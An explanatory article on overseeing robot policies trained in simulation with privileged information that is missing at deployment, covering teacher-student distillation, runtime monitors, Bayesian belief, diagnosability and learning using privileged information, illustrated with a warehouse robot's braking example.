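# Overseeing systems trained with simulator information that is missing at deployment

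## What the simulator knows and the deployed system does not

Engineers often train robots and other learned systems in a simulator, a program that computes how a modelled world changes from one instant to the next. Simulated practice is fast and cheap, and a simulated fall damages nothing. The simulator also holds an exact value for everything in its world, including quantities that no sensor on the finished machine can measure, and training methods rely heavily on these values. Neither the deployed machine nor the people and programs that monitor it have such values, so anyone overseeing the system has less information about its situation than its developers had during training.

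Training with information that only the simulator has is common. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands. Fifty-four of them learn by trial and error in simulation from quantities that a real hand cannot sense, and 23 train a second controller that works without those quantities. Newer work on hands tends to learn from human demonstrations instead, as 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 do.

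### Why a simulator can report any variable

A physics simulator needs a number for everything that affects the motion it computes. The *Simulation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, describes two data structures. One describes the world, including the masses of bodies and the friction of their surfaces. The other is a workspace that holds the current positions and velocities. At every step the engine works out which bodies are touching and what forces act between them, computes the accelerations, and advances time by a small interval. The intermediate results stay in the workspace, where any other program can read them, so a developer can look up the force on a fingertip. A developer can also copy the whole state and run it forward twice with identical results, or change one number, such as the friction of the floor, and see what would have happened.

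The simulator also records the positions of other actors. A simulated pedestrian behind a parked van has coordinates even when no camera can see them. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used such records to give a simulated car a map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around it.

To determine whether a task succeeded, the simulator also needs a rule that somebody has to write. For "place the object on the stand", the rule might require only that the object be less than 3 cm sideways from the stand and that the gripper have received the command to open. The simulator evaluates the rule exactly, but the rule can be wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the rules of 142 simulated tasks. A language model compared each instruction with its rule, proposed situations in which the two would conflict, and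 built them in the simulator. A second model judged the rendered pictures without access to the code. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. The rule for the stand counted the task as done while the gripper still held the object 21 cm in the air. Another rule counted a bottle as shaken when the robot had only lifted it 3 cm. Twenty-one of the defects had the opposite effect, rejecting runs that had followed the instruction. Repairing the rules changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's runs.

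Ground truth means the real value of a quantity or outcome, not an estimate of it. The term fits a simulator's friction coefficient better than its success label, because the label depends on a rule for what counts as success, and research groups use different rules. Among the grasping papers in Abuelsamen's survey, one counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another requires half a second. An overseer who receives a success rate from the developers should first ask to see the rule behind it.

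A simulator stores the physical properties of its terrain, but a real site has no such record to read. Friction depends on both surfaces in contact and can change from moment to moment, and a robot learns about it mostly by pushing against the floor. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) points out that cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance by laser, cannot reliably measure friction or how far the ground will give. Snow, water and vegetation also obstruct these sensors. A site's owner can install more instruments, but each measures one quantity, with noise, in the places it covers.

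### The basic terms

The state is everything about the system and its surroundings that determines what can happen next. An observation is what the deployed system's sensors deliver, usually a partial and noisy view of the state. A policy is the learned rule that turns observations, or states, into actions. Privileged information is information that developers have during training and the system lacks in use. Lee and colleagues, who trained a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground, wrote the relation as

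s = (o, x)

where s is the state, o stands for the measurements available on the robot and x for the privileged information. Their x contained the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction, and the pushes that the simulator applied during training. On the real robot x disappears. Even o gets worse, because sensor readings and an estimate of the body's speed replace the simulator's exact figures.

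A quantity is privileged if the deployed system lacks access to it, however important it is. If a robot had a reliable friction sensor, friction would be part of its observation o and would no longer be privileged.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) call a policy latent if it takes the state as its input, which confines it to the simulator, and executable if it takes only the history of observations and actions. The history matters because a single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving, while several in a row do. A teacher is a policy trained with privileged information, and a student is a deployable policy trained to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from observations alone. *Leveraging Privileged Information*, a lesson in NVIDIA's robotics course, describes the usual order of work, in which developers train the teacher, then train the student,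 and then put the student on the robot.

The last term is the runtime monitor, an oversight program that watches a running system and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Developers need one because, as the survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) notes, it is difficult to prove before release that a large neural network will behave safely in surroundings that are hard to model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a monitor as a function that assigns a risk between 0 and 1 to each sequence of observations. In its example of a landing aircraft, the risk depends on the actual positions of vehicles on the ground, but the monitor has only their perceived positions. *RoboMonitor* (2026) presents a monitor for robot tasks that receives only the task instruction and the camera images at deployment. Like the student,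 such monitors have only the observations available at deployment, and even the best monitor those observations allow will sometimes get the risk wrong.

### Where the idea came from

The framework is older than its use in robotics. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, proposed in 2006 that a learning machine could benefit from "hidden information" supplied by a teacher. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) developed this idea as learning using privileged information. It extends the usual training pairs (x, y), an example and its correct answer, to triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is extra information available only for the training examples. (Here x is the ordinary input, unlike the x of Lee and colleagues.) *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting, before an operation, a patient's condition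 three weeks after it. Hospital records of earlier patients include complications during surgery, which can help the machine learn the prediction rule even though they are not yet known for a new patient. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) summarises another demonstration, in which the task was to distinguish tiny images of the digits 5 and 8, and the privileged information was an expert's poetic description of each image, scored for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) connected the framework to the training of one network on another's outputs. Robotics researchers began using privileged teachers in earnest in about 2019, first with the simulated car of Chen and colleagues and a year later with the walking robot of Lee and colleagues.

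### A robot that has to stop within one metre

A warehouse robot makes the consequences easy to calculate. It carries goods along the aisles and needs to stop within 1 m when something appears in front of it. Its brakes act after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At a speed of v metres per second, on a floor with friction coefficient μ, its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.2v + v² / (2 × μ × 9.81)

The first term is the distance the robot covers before braking starts. The second is the distance over which friction, with a force of μ × m × 9.81, absorbs the kinetic energy ½mv². Here 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity, and the mass m cancels out. Of the floors the robot will meet, 98% are dry, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, and 2% are slippery, with a μ of 0.1.

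| Floor | Friction | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 2.0 m/s (teacher) | 0.65 m |
| Slippery | 0.1 | 1.2 m/s (teacher) | 0.97 m |
| Slippery | 0.1 | 2.0 m/s (the dry-floor speed) | 2.44 m |

The teacher receives the friction as an input and uses it to choose its speed. On slippery floors it has almost no stopping distance to spare, since at 1.22 m/s the robot would need the whole metre. The student instead has a camera and wheel sensors. If slippery floors look the same to the camera as the others, a student that drives at 2.0 m/s everywhere will stop in time on 98% of floors and overshoot by nearly a metre and a half on the rest.

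### The policy loses inputs and the overseer loses labels

At deployment, the policy loses an input, the friction, that determined the right speed. Whether the student can compensate depends on whether it can infer the friction from what it still observes. Lee (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that exact imitation may be impossible if the teacher relies on a fact that the student cannot infer from its history. The student then has to learn a response that is safe whether the friction is high or low, or the robot needs another sensor.

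The overseer also loses the labels that the simulator attaches to every braking manoeuvre, which record whether the robot stopped within 1 m. Developers use those labels to count failures, compare versions and find the floors that cause trouble. Nobody records them at the warehouse. In robotics research, people usually record the outcomes themselves, which *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes as tedious and open to bias. *AutoEval* (2025) instead uses a trained image classifier, which only approximates the true outcome. Physical testing is also done on a smaller scale. Lee and colleagues ran 100 trials for each test of their walking robot in simulation and ten for each step height on the physical machine.

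The robot's own report is a poor substitute for the simulator's record. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg, and made some attempts fail by shifting the objects slightly and changing the friction. Each attempt received two labels, one from a simple success check on the robot's joint signals and one from the simulator's record of where the object ended up. The simulator's record showed that 238 of the 500 cube transfers that passed the robot's check had failed (47.6%), as had 159 of the 500 insertions that passed (31.8%). Because the failures were deliberately induced and the check was loose, these rates do not predict how often a working robot will misreport.

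The second loss can matter even when the student performs well. In *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a walking robot replaces the missing friction and payload values with an internal estimate computed from its recent movements. The paper notes that this estimate does not have to be correct in a "ground truth" sense as long as it leads to the right action. This is a sensible way to build a policy, but it gives an overseer no friction reading to check.

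Suppose the warehouse student also estimates friction from how its wheels slip. If it mistakes a slippery floor for a dry one, its log will show a dry floor, a speed of 2.0 m/s and a brake command, which are all consistent. A monitor that compares the speed with the estimated friction will pass the run because it relies on the same wrong estimate. If the observations determined the friction conclusively, a monitor could use them too, and both losses would shrink. Even then, someone would need evidence that the estimate, which the developers validated against simulator labels, is still accurate on these floors. Solving the second problem also doesn't solve the first, because the robot can still enter the slippery aisle too fast even if an inspector with a tape measure labels every stop.

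In Vapnik and Izmailov's surgical example, the hospital can check the prediction against the patient's condition three weeks after the operation. When a warehouse vehicle stops, there is no record to check the prediction against unless someone arranges for one. Wheel sensors help least when they are most needed, because a locked wheel slides without turning and the sensors underestimate the distance travelled.

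An overseer can check the student's list of inputs for simulator variables included by mistake, an error that Lee's lecture notes single out. The overseer can also rerun every simulated stop and measure its distance. On a real floor with friction of 0.07, however, slightly lower than any in training, the formula gives a stopping distance of 1.29 m at the teacher's cautious speed of 1.2 m/s, but the robot's log could look the same as for a stop of 0.97 m.

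## Listing the lost variables and testing which can be recovered

A real project loses many variables at once, not just an obvious one like friction in the warehouse example. Some are easy to overlook because they appear in a term of the reward or a line of a test script. Developers can find them by making a list before they choose a training method, and the list affects that choice. In experiments with a legged robot that finds its way by touch alone, *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (2026) found that the teacher's knowledge mattered less than the student's ability to work out the same facts from its own sensors. It also found that a teacher that performed the task better could be worse to learn from.

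### Making the list

Simulator variables enter a project in four places. The reward, the score that guides trial-and-error training, often uses exact speeds and distances. The teacher takes privileged inputs. The tests use the true outcome of each run. Safety rules refer to physical facts, as in "no faster than 1.2 m/s on a slippery floor". The developers search the code and documents for all four and list each variable with the places that use it. For robot hands, Abuelsamen lists the usual variables: the position and velocity of the object, contact forces, mass and friction.

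Next they sort the variables by whether the deployed system can measure or infer them. Measured variables, such as joint angles on most robots, have their own sensors. An inferable variable has no sensor but can be estimated from data collected during ordinary operation. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) describes a walking robot that estimates its forward speed from recent readings of its internal sensors. The mean squared error in simulation was 0.00215, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 cm per second.

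Other variables can be inferred only after a delay or a deliberate test. In *PhyPush* (2026), a robot arm can estimate an object's mass and friction only after pushing it once across a table, using the velocity of the arm's own tip. Some variables stay hidden however long the machine waits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives absolute position as an example. A robot can add up its own movements, but it cannot determine from its internal sensors where it started or which way it was facing.

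For the warehouse robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Variable | Used by | Status on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | Reward, safety rule | Measured |
| Speed over the ground | Reward, teacher | Inferable from wheel speed, unless a wheel slides |
| Mass of the load | Teacher | Inferable only after the robot has accelerated |
| Friction of the floor | Teacher, safety rule | Inferable only after braking |
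| Person hidden behind a shelf | Tests, safety rule | Not inferable |
| Distance covered in a stop | Tests | Not inferable if the wheels lock |

Each entry should also state when the variable must be recovered. An emergency stop reveals something about the friction, but too late for the policy to choose a safer speed for that stop. Someone investigating the accident the next day can still use that information, so friction may be recoverable for the investigator but not for the policy.

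### Belief and decodability error

To say how far the observations determine a variable, researchers use the belief: the probability distribution over possible states, given all observations and actions so far. The machine starts with a prior distribution and updates it at every step by Bayes' rule. After action a and new observation x, the belief in state s′ becomes

b_new(s′) = c × P(x | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

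The sum over all previous states s gives the predicted probability of each state s′ after the action. The factor P(x | s′) puts more weight on states that make the new observation likely, and the constant c scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Song and colleagues, who use the idea to study when a student can imitate its teacher, define the decodability error at a given time step as

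ε = E[1 − max b(s)]

The error is one minus the probability that the belief assigns to its most likely state, averaged over one policy's runs. An error of zero means that the state can always be determined from the history. A different policy can have a different error with the same sensors, because it goes to different places and produces different readings.

### What a slip sensor reveals

Suppose the warehouse robot has a slip sensor. During braking it fires with probability 0.9 on a slippery floor and 0.05 on a dry one. At steady speed it fires with probability 0.05 on both. Two per cent of floors are slippery, so the belief starts at 2%. If the sensor fires once while the robot brakes, Bayes' rule gives

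0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 27%

The floor is still probably dry, because dry floors are so common that their rare false firings outnumber the true ones.

| Evidence | Probability that the floor is slippery |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Steady driving, any number of readings | 2% |
| One braking, sensor silent | 0.2% |
| One braking, sensor fires | 27% |
| Two brakings on the same floor, sensor fires both times | 87% |

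Steady driving leaves the belief at 2% no matter how many readings come in. Firings occur at the same rate on both floors, so each reading multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

The 87% figure holds only if the sensor's errors are independent. If dirt on the sensor caused the first firing, it will probably cause another, and in the extreme case the second firing adds no information and the probability stays at 27%. Both figures also depend on the prior, which is the share of floors at the site that are slippery. If that share were 0.5%, the probability after one firing would be 8%, and if it were 10%, the probability would be 67%. Developers choose the share in simulation, but somebody has to estimate it for the warehouse.

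A low average decodability error for friction can hide mistakes on slippery floors. Before any braking, the error is 2%, since the belief gives 98% to "dry". After one braking it is still exactly 2%, because "dry" remains the likelier answer whether or not the sensor fires. A belief that never moves from 98% dry has the same 2% error, but its likeliest answer is wrong on every slippery floor. After two brakings the average error falls to 0.6%, but the likeliest answer is still wrong on 19% of slippery floors. An overseer should therefore ask for the error on the dangerous cases separately from the average.

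### Restating a safety rule in terms of observations

Developers usually write safety rules about the system's state, which for a warehouse robot includes the floor's real friction. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* formalizes this with a risk function, which gives the probability that the system will break the safety rule within the next h steps, given the sequence of states so far. If the robot is moving at 2.0 m/s with an obstacle 1 m ahead, the risk of overshooting is 1 on a slippery floor and 0 on a dry one.

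A monitor receives only the observations, and the ideal monitor is the function of them with the smallest error, by whatever measure the developers have chosen. If they choose mean squared error, the ideal monitor reports the average of the state risks, weighted by the belief. For the warehouse robot, this is the probability that the floor is slippery. After one firing it reports 27%, which is correct as an average over many such floors, although the actual risk on each floor is either 0 or 1.

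Any monitor that uses only observations will give a dry floor and a slippery one the same score when both produce the same observations. A rule about simulator states can be translated exactly into a rule about observations only if all the states that fit a given observation sequence have the same risk. Otherwise, the developers have to use a different rule and accept some errors.

Suppose the robot must drive no faster than 1.2 m/s on slippery floors, and 200 of the 10,000 floors it meets are slippery. One replacement for this rule is to brake once as a test and slow down if the sensor fires. The robot then slows on 180 of the slippery floors, misses 20, and slows needlessly on 490 dry ones. If it brakes twice and slows only when the sensor fires both times, it slows needlessly on about 25 dry floors but misses 38 slippery ones. If it drives at 1.2 m/s everywhere, it misses no slippery floors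 but slows needlessly on all 9,800 dry ones. The original rule doesn't determine which replacement is best. Somebody has to weigh a collision against lost time, and the overseer should know who did so and with what figures.

A longer history of readings can recover some of the lost information. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car whose sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" both on ice and when the car has left the road. The probability that the car is off the road is 10% after the readings "dry, icy" and rises to 59% after "dry, icy, icy". The probability of getting those three readings and still being on the ice is 9/40, and the probability of getting them and being off the road is 13/40, so the risk given the readings is 13/22, or 59%. A monitor that looked only at the last reading could not tell the two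 histories apart, because both end in "icy".

The calculation needs probabilities for everything the system and its surroundings might do, and sometimes nobody has them. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an aircraft approaching a runway that a maintenance vehicle may or may not cross. They take the highest risk over all the ways the vehicle might behave when they have no probability for its choices. The same approach would suit a warehouse whose share of slippery floors lies between 0.5% and 10%. The monitor would use the 10% figure and report 67% after one firing.

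### Diagnosability

Some decisions require certainty that a particular event, such as a brake failure, has happened. Engineers call a system diagnosable if its observations always reveal such a fault within a fixed delay. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, credits the concept to 1995 work by Meera Sampath and colleagues. If the delay is D steps, then D steps after any fault, every run consistent with the observations so far contains that fault, so an observer can rule out all fault-free explanations.

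Bollig illustrates the definition with a machine that shows the symbol p at every step and can suffer a hidden error. If the machine always switches to the symbol r two steps after an error, it is diagnosable with a delay of two. If it keeps showing p forever, it is not diagnosable. In a less obvious variant, the machine always switches to r after an error, but the switch can take any length of time. An observer will eventually learn of every error, but detection with no time limit is of little use to a robot that has to brake within a metre. This variant is not diagnosable either, because no delay D is long enough for every error.

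Two runs with identical observations, one with the fault and one without, are enough to show that a fault is not diagnosable. Any alarm computed from the observations must respond the same way in both runs, so it either raises a false alarm in the healthy run or misses the fault in the other. Better software and more training data cannot help, because the monitor never receives the information that distinguishes the two runs.

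Two runs whose observations match until D steps after the fault show only that the fault can't be diagnosed within D steps. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) states that a system is not diagnosable exactly when such a pair exists for every delay D. One pair whose observations never diverge is enough to show that a system is not diagnosable, because it covers every delay. The warehouse robot produces such a pair when it drives at a steady 2.0 m/s down a dry aisle and down a slippery one, with the sensor silent in both.

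Bollig shows that a program can decide in polynomial time whether a finite-state system has a pair for a given delay. A real robot has far too many states for an exhaustive search, but its developers can still look for pairs in the simulator by repeating a run with a different friction and comparing the logs. If they find a pair, friction cannot always be recovered from the simulated robot's logs. A failed search is only weak evidence that friction can be recovered, since a pair may exist in runs they did not try.

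The definition counts every possible run, however unlikely, which is a drawback when sensors are noisy. On a slippery floor, the slip sensor could stay silent through ten brakings in a row, as it usually would on a dry floor, so the robot is not diagnosable even if it brakes constantly. But the chance of even three silent brakings on a slippery floor is only one in a thousand. The belief is a better guide for such a sensor. It soon becomes accurate on most floors if the robot brakes but never changes if the robot drives steadily, whereas the strict definition treats both cases alike.

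The robot's behaviour is therefore part of the diagnosis. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) observes that engineers often design the controller and the diagnostic system separately, which can make faults harder to detect, and proposes designing the two together. The warehouse robot's controller could brake briefly at the entrance to every aisle to test the floor. This takes time, and the robot has to do the test at a speed that is safe on a slippery floor, because it does not yet know whether the floor is slippery.

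### Inconclusive verdicts

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks a running system against a formal rule and returns one of three verdicts. In Bollig's definition, the verdict is "true" if every run that fits the observations obeys the rule, "false" if every such run breaks it, and "?" otherwise. Later observations cannot change a "true" or "false" verdict.

A question mark can mean either that the deciding event has not happened yet or that the monitor's sensors will never provide enough information to decide, in which case waiting is pointless. Bollig uses the established term "ugly" for a sequence of observations that stays inconclusive however it continues. Some rules have this problem even when the monitor observes everything. For example, no finite record can show whether a robot obeys or violates the rule "The robot returns to its charger again and again, forever."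 Adding a deadline, such as a return at least every eight hours, makes the rule checkable.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) assigns different verdicts to the two kinds of uncertainty. A standard monitor treats any unreported fact as false. In the paper's example, a simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and its monitor cannot always tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another. One rule describes a rover that finds no cut and moves on to the next barrel, and another forbids it to return to base unless there is gamma radiation. The monitor's record mentioned neither a cut nor gamma radiation, so the standard monitor reported that the rover had fulfilled the first rule and broken the second. Both verdicts were wrong, because the barrels had cuts and gamma radiation was present.

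Their own monitor can also return "undefined", when no continuation that it could observe would either satisfy or violate the rule. It has two intermediate verdicts, one for when it can no longer observe a violation of the rule and one for when it can no longer observe the rule being satisfied. Whenever it returns true or false, a monitor with full information would return the same verdict.

With probabilities, an inconclusive verdict covers a range of risks. Van der Maas and Junges allow two thresholds, and call a sequence of observations safe if its risk is below the lower one, unsafe if above the upper one, and inconclusive in between. If the warehouse chose 1% and 50%, a silent braking (0.2%) would count as safe and two firings (87%) as unsafe. One firing (27%) would be inconclusive, and so would a whole shift of steady driving (2%). The overseer should check how the monitoring software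 displays such a shift. If it shows a green light whenever there is no alarm, an inconclusive shift will appear safe.

### Training a predictor for each variable

Developers can seldom compute the belief for a real robot, because they would need the probability of every possible camera image in every state. In practice, they run the robot in simulation, record its sensor readings alongside the true values of the listed variables, and train a neural network to predict each variable from the recent readings and actions. They then measure the network's error on held-out runs, and should compare it with the error of always guessing the variable's average. If the network does no better, it has learned nothing useful about that variable from the readings.

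Song and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated walking and running bodies. They collected 2,000 runs for each of three tasks, trained networks to predict the state from the last one to five camera images, and checked them on 100 further runs. They rescaled every variable to the same spread, so that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow and 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle. Camera images show a limb's position much better than how fast it is turning. The test should report the error for each variable separately, because a single average would have hidden this difference.

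A predictor can also show which sensors matter and when. Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterity*, trained a humanoid robot to handle objects without cameras or touch sensors. With each policy they trained a separate estimator on the same readings. The estimator had no influence on the robot, so it only measured what the readings contained. In one task, the robot used its foot to feel for a football placed somewhere in a 30 by 40 cm area. The estimator's error averaged 9.5 cm over the whole attempt, including the time before the foot found the ball. Always guessing the middle of the area would give an average error of about 13 cm at the start. In the manipulation tasks, the errors fell rapidly after an informative contact, as expected for variables that need a deliberate test.

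In a walking task, the same researchers removed inputs one at a time. The error in estimating the body's tilt and motion rose from 0.21 to 0.33 without the inertial sensor, and to 0.41 when the record of the previous command was also removed. The gap between a joint's commanded and actual positions depends on the force acting on it, so a log of commands can be used to estimate that force roughly. A warehouse that stores sensor readings but discards commands may therefore lose evidence about its floors.

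A high error does not prove that a variable is unrecoverable. As Song and colleagues point out, the network may be too small, the data too limited, the training poor or the history too short. They found the largest errors at the start of each run, when the network already had every available image, which suggests real ambiguity about the starting state. Training a separate network for each time step made little difference. Even so, they do not treat the result as proof, partly because their networks received only images, not past actions. Developers who get a high error can try larger networks and longer histories. If the error stays high, finding two simulated runs with identical logs but different values of the variable would be stronger evidence that it is unrecoverable, because this test does not depend on any predictor.

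A low error can also mislead, for instance if the runs come from the wrong policy. The warehouse teacher sets its speed by the friction, so a network trained on the teacher's runs can infer the friction from the speed without error. This does not work on the student's runs, because the student sets its speed without access to the friction. The developers should therefore repeat the test on runs of the policy they intend to release.

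Low error in simulation may also fail to carry over to the real machine. *Physical AI* warns that conditions outside the training range, such as loose scree more slippery than any simulated ground, can invalidate a learned estimate. Bhatt and colleagues say that each of their estimators assumes the kind of object used in training. The slip sensor's error rates also come from the simulator. Suppose a polished but dry warehouse floor sets the sensor off in 30% of brakings instead of 5%. Two firings would then mean a 16% chance of a slippery floor, but the monitor, still using the old rates, would report 87%.

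An overseer can compare the list with the code, rerun the predictors in the simulator and replay any two runs that have identical logs. For the real warehouse, the overseer also needs to know how often the sensor fires on floors with measured friction. In 20 brakings on a floor known to be dry, the sensor would fire about once if its rate were 5% and about six times if it were 30%.

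## Deciding whether privileged information is worth using

The simulator supplies some variables on the list for every training run, but they will stay hidden from the deployed system. Using them takes work because developers usually have to train and tune a second model. Supervised learning is the simplest setting for asking whether the benefit is worth the work. There, a model learns to give an answer y from an input x, and its answers do not affect what it observes next. Each training example is one of Vapnik's triples (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the privileged information.

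The warehouse developers might want a classifier that predicts whether the robot, driving at 2.0 m/s, could stop within 1 m. The input x is the camera image and the wheel readings, y is yes or no, and x\* could be the exact stopping distance. If friction varies continuously from floor to floor, the distance gives a learner more information than the label. Floors with friction of 0.35 and 0.33 give stops of 0.98 m and 1.02 m, so they get opposite labels although they are almost the same. The distances show that both are borderline, so the learner should give little weight to separating them.

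Privileged information cannot raise the limit on what x reveals. Like the ideal monitor's risk estimate, the best possible prediction from x alone is an average over what stays hidden:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, x\*) × P(x\* | x)

The average is the same whether or not the training used x\*, so x\* can at most help a model get closer to it, with fewer examples or less computation.

### SVM+ and the faster learning rate

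Vapnik's method, SVM+, uses x\* to model how hard each example is. It extends the support vector machine (SVM), which classifies examples by the side of a boundary on which they fall. With labels of +1 and −1, training looks for weights w and an offset b that put every example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. Usually no boundary manages this, so the SVM allows each example a shortfall ξ, called its slack, and minimises

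½‖w‖² + C × Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The constant C sets how heavily the SVM penalizes slack. Easy examples need no slack, while borderline or mislabelled ones need a lot. Vapnik and Izmailov point out that the SVM has to estimate a slack for every example as well as the weights, so it always has more unknowns than examples. If an oracle supplied the correct slacks, the SVM would only have to estimate the weights and the offset.

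SVM+ substitutes x\* for the oracle. It sets ξᵢ = w\*·xᵢ\* + b\*, a "correcting function" that predicts each example's slack from its privileged information, and learns w\* and b\* together with w and b. The number of unknowns then depends on the length of x\* and doesn't grow with the number of examples. After training, the developers discard the correcting function and keep the classifier, which needs only x.

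The claimed benefit of privileged information is faster learning. When some boundary separates the n training examples without error, the theoretical bound on the classifier's extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the bound takes twice as many examples. Otherwise the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many. Vapnik and Izmailov equate 320 examples at the faster rate with 100,000 at the slower one.

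They prove the fast rate for an SVM given the oracle's slacks. For real privileged information, their bound also depends on how quickly the correcting function improves, which in standard situations is again the slow rate. They call it a "guess" that a good teacher can choose an x\* that does better. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, give conditions under which this happens. Some correcting function must reproduce the losses of the best available classifier on every example, and the combined problem, with x\* included, must be learnable at the fast rate. They also construct a case that meets these conditions, in which two rules have errors just under and just over 25%. An ordinary learner needs many examples to tell which rule is better, but an x\* designed for the purpose allows learning at the rate of 1/n.

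Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in that proof. The error concerns capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the capacity of the combined problem is the sum of the capacities for x and x\*. In the counterexample, the rules for x and the rules for x\* each have capacity d, but the combined problem has capacity 3d. The corrected bound is still proportional to the sum, so the correction changes the constants more than the rate. The paper's second result matters more in practice. It shows that worst-case guarantees cannot beat ordinary learning unless the capacity of the rules for x\* is similar to or smaller than that of the rules for x. Rules that use a single friction coefficient might meet this condition, but a flexible network that reads the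 simulator's whole state probably would not.

SVM+ also assumes that examples which are easy or hard to judge from x\* are likewise easy or hard to judge from x. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) states this explicitly. A dry floor that looks wet violates this assumption, because it is easy to judge from the stopping distance but hard to judge from the camera image.

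### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed a method that works with any kind of model, including neural networks. Generalized distillation has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict y from x\*.
2. Run the teacher on the training examples and soften its predictions. The teacher gives each possible answer a score. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities gives the soft label s.
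3. Train a student on x to match both the true label and the soft one, by minimising (1 − λ) × loss(y, student) + λ × loss(s, student).

If the teacher scores "stops in time" at 4 and "overshoots" at 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at temperature T = 1, and 73% and 27% at T = 4. The higher temperature makes differences in the teacher's confidence easier for the student to learn from. The imitation weight λ ranges from 0, where the student learns only from the true labels, to 1, where it learns only from the teacher. Developers use a similar procedure to train robot policies, where the student's actions also change what it observes.

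Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect a benefit when the teacher's rule is simple, when it fits the truth better than the student's rule could, and when soft labels teach faster than hard ones. They expect the largest benefit when data are scarce. Their argument assumes these rates of learning without deriving them. To test the argument, they simulated four kinds of privileged information x\*, each with 200 training examples of 50 numbers and 10,000 test examples.

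| Content of x\* | Teacher | Model without x\* | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels contain errors | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The input without its noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three relevant numbers, the same three in every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three relevant numbers, a different three in each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first and third cases, x\* helps the student find a rule that it can apply to x. In the first, the distance exposes the wrong labels, and in the third, the three relevant numbers show which inputs to ignore. In the second case, noise as large as the signal hides information that the student cannot recover. Even a perfect rule for x would therefore be right only 75% of the time, so the student cannot close most of the gap with the teacher. In the fourth, the teacher receives only the three relevant numbers,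 while the student receives all 50 with nothing to indicate which three matter for that example.

A hidden friction value resembles the second case if slippery floors look and feel like dry ones until the robot brakes. It resembles the third if wet floors have a characteristic sheen somewhere in a large image and the learner has to find it. The predictors from the previous step, which estimate each variable from the sensor readings, help to distinguish these cases before anyone builds a teacher.

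### Gains that disappeared under controls

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran several well-known experiments and found other explanations for the gains. They began with the two successful simulations in the table and added training examples. With 200 examples, the exact distance raised accuracy from 87% to 95%. With 1,000, the model without x\* reached 94%, and with 2,000 it matched the model with it. The advantage of knowing the three relevant numbers lasted longer but was gone at 5,000 examples.

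Another experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues used handwritten digits. The teacher had images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the student had the same images reduced to 7 by 7. When training stopped after 50 passes through the data, the student did better than a model without a teacher. Provodin and colleagues let all the models continue training, and the difference soon vanished. The original comparison also didn't count the teacher's own 50 passes, so the student's result had taken 100 passes in total.

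In the third case, the task was to predict the torque at each of a robot arm's seven joints from 21 measurements, and the teacher knew the torques at the other six. Provodin and colleagues found that the original code divided the soft labels by the temperature, when it should have divided the scores used to compute them. Higher temperatures therefore pushed the student's targets towards zero. Replacing the teacher with a constant zero gave the best student, so the improvement did not come from the other torques.

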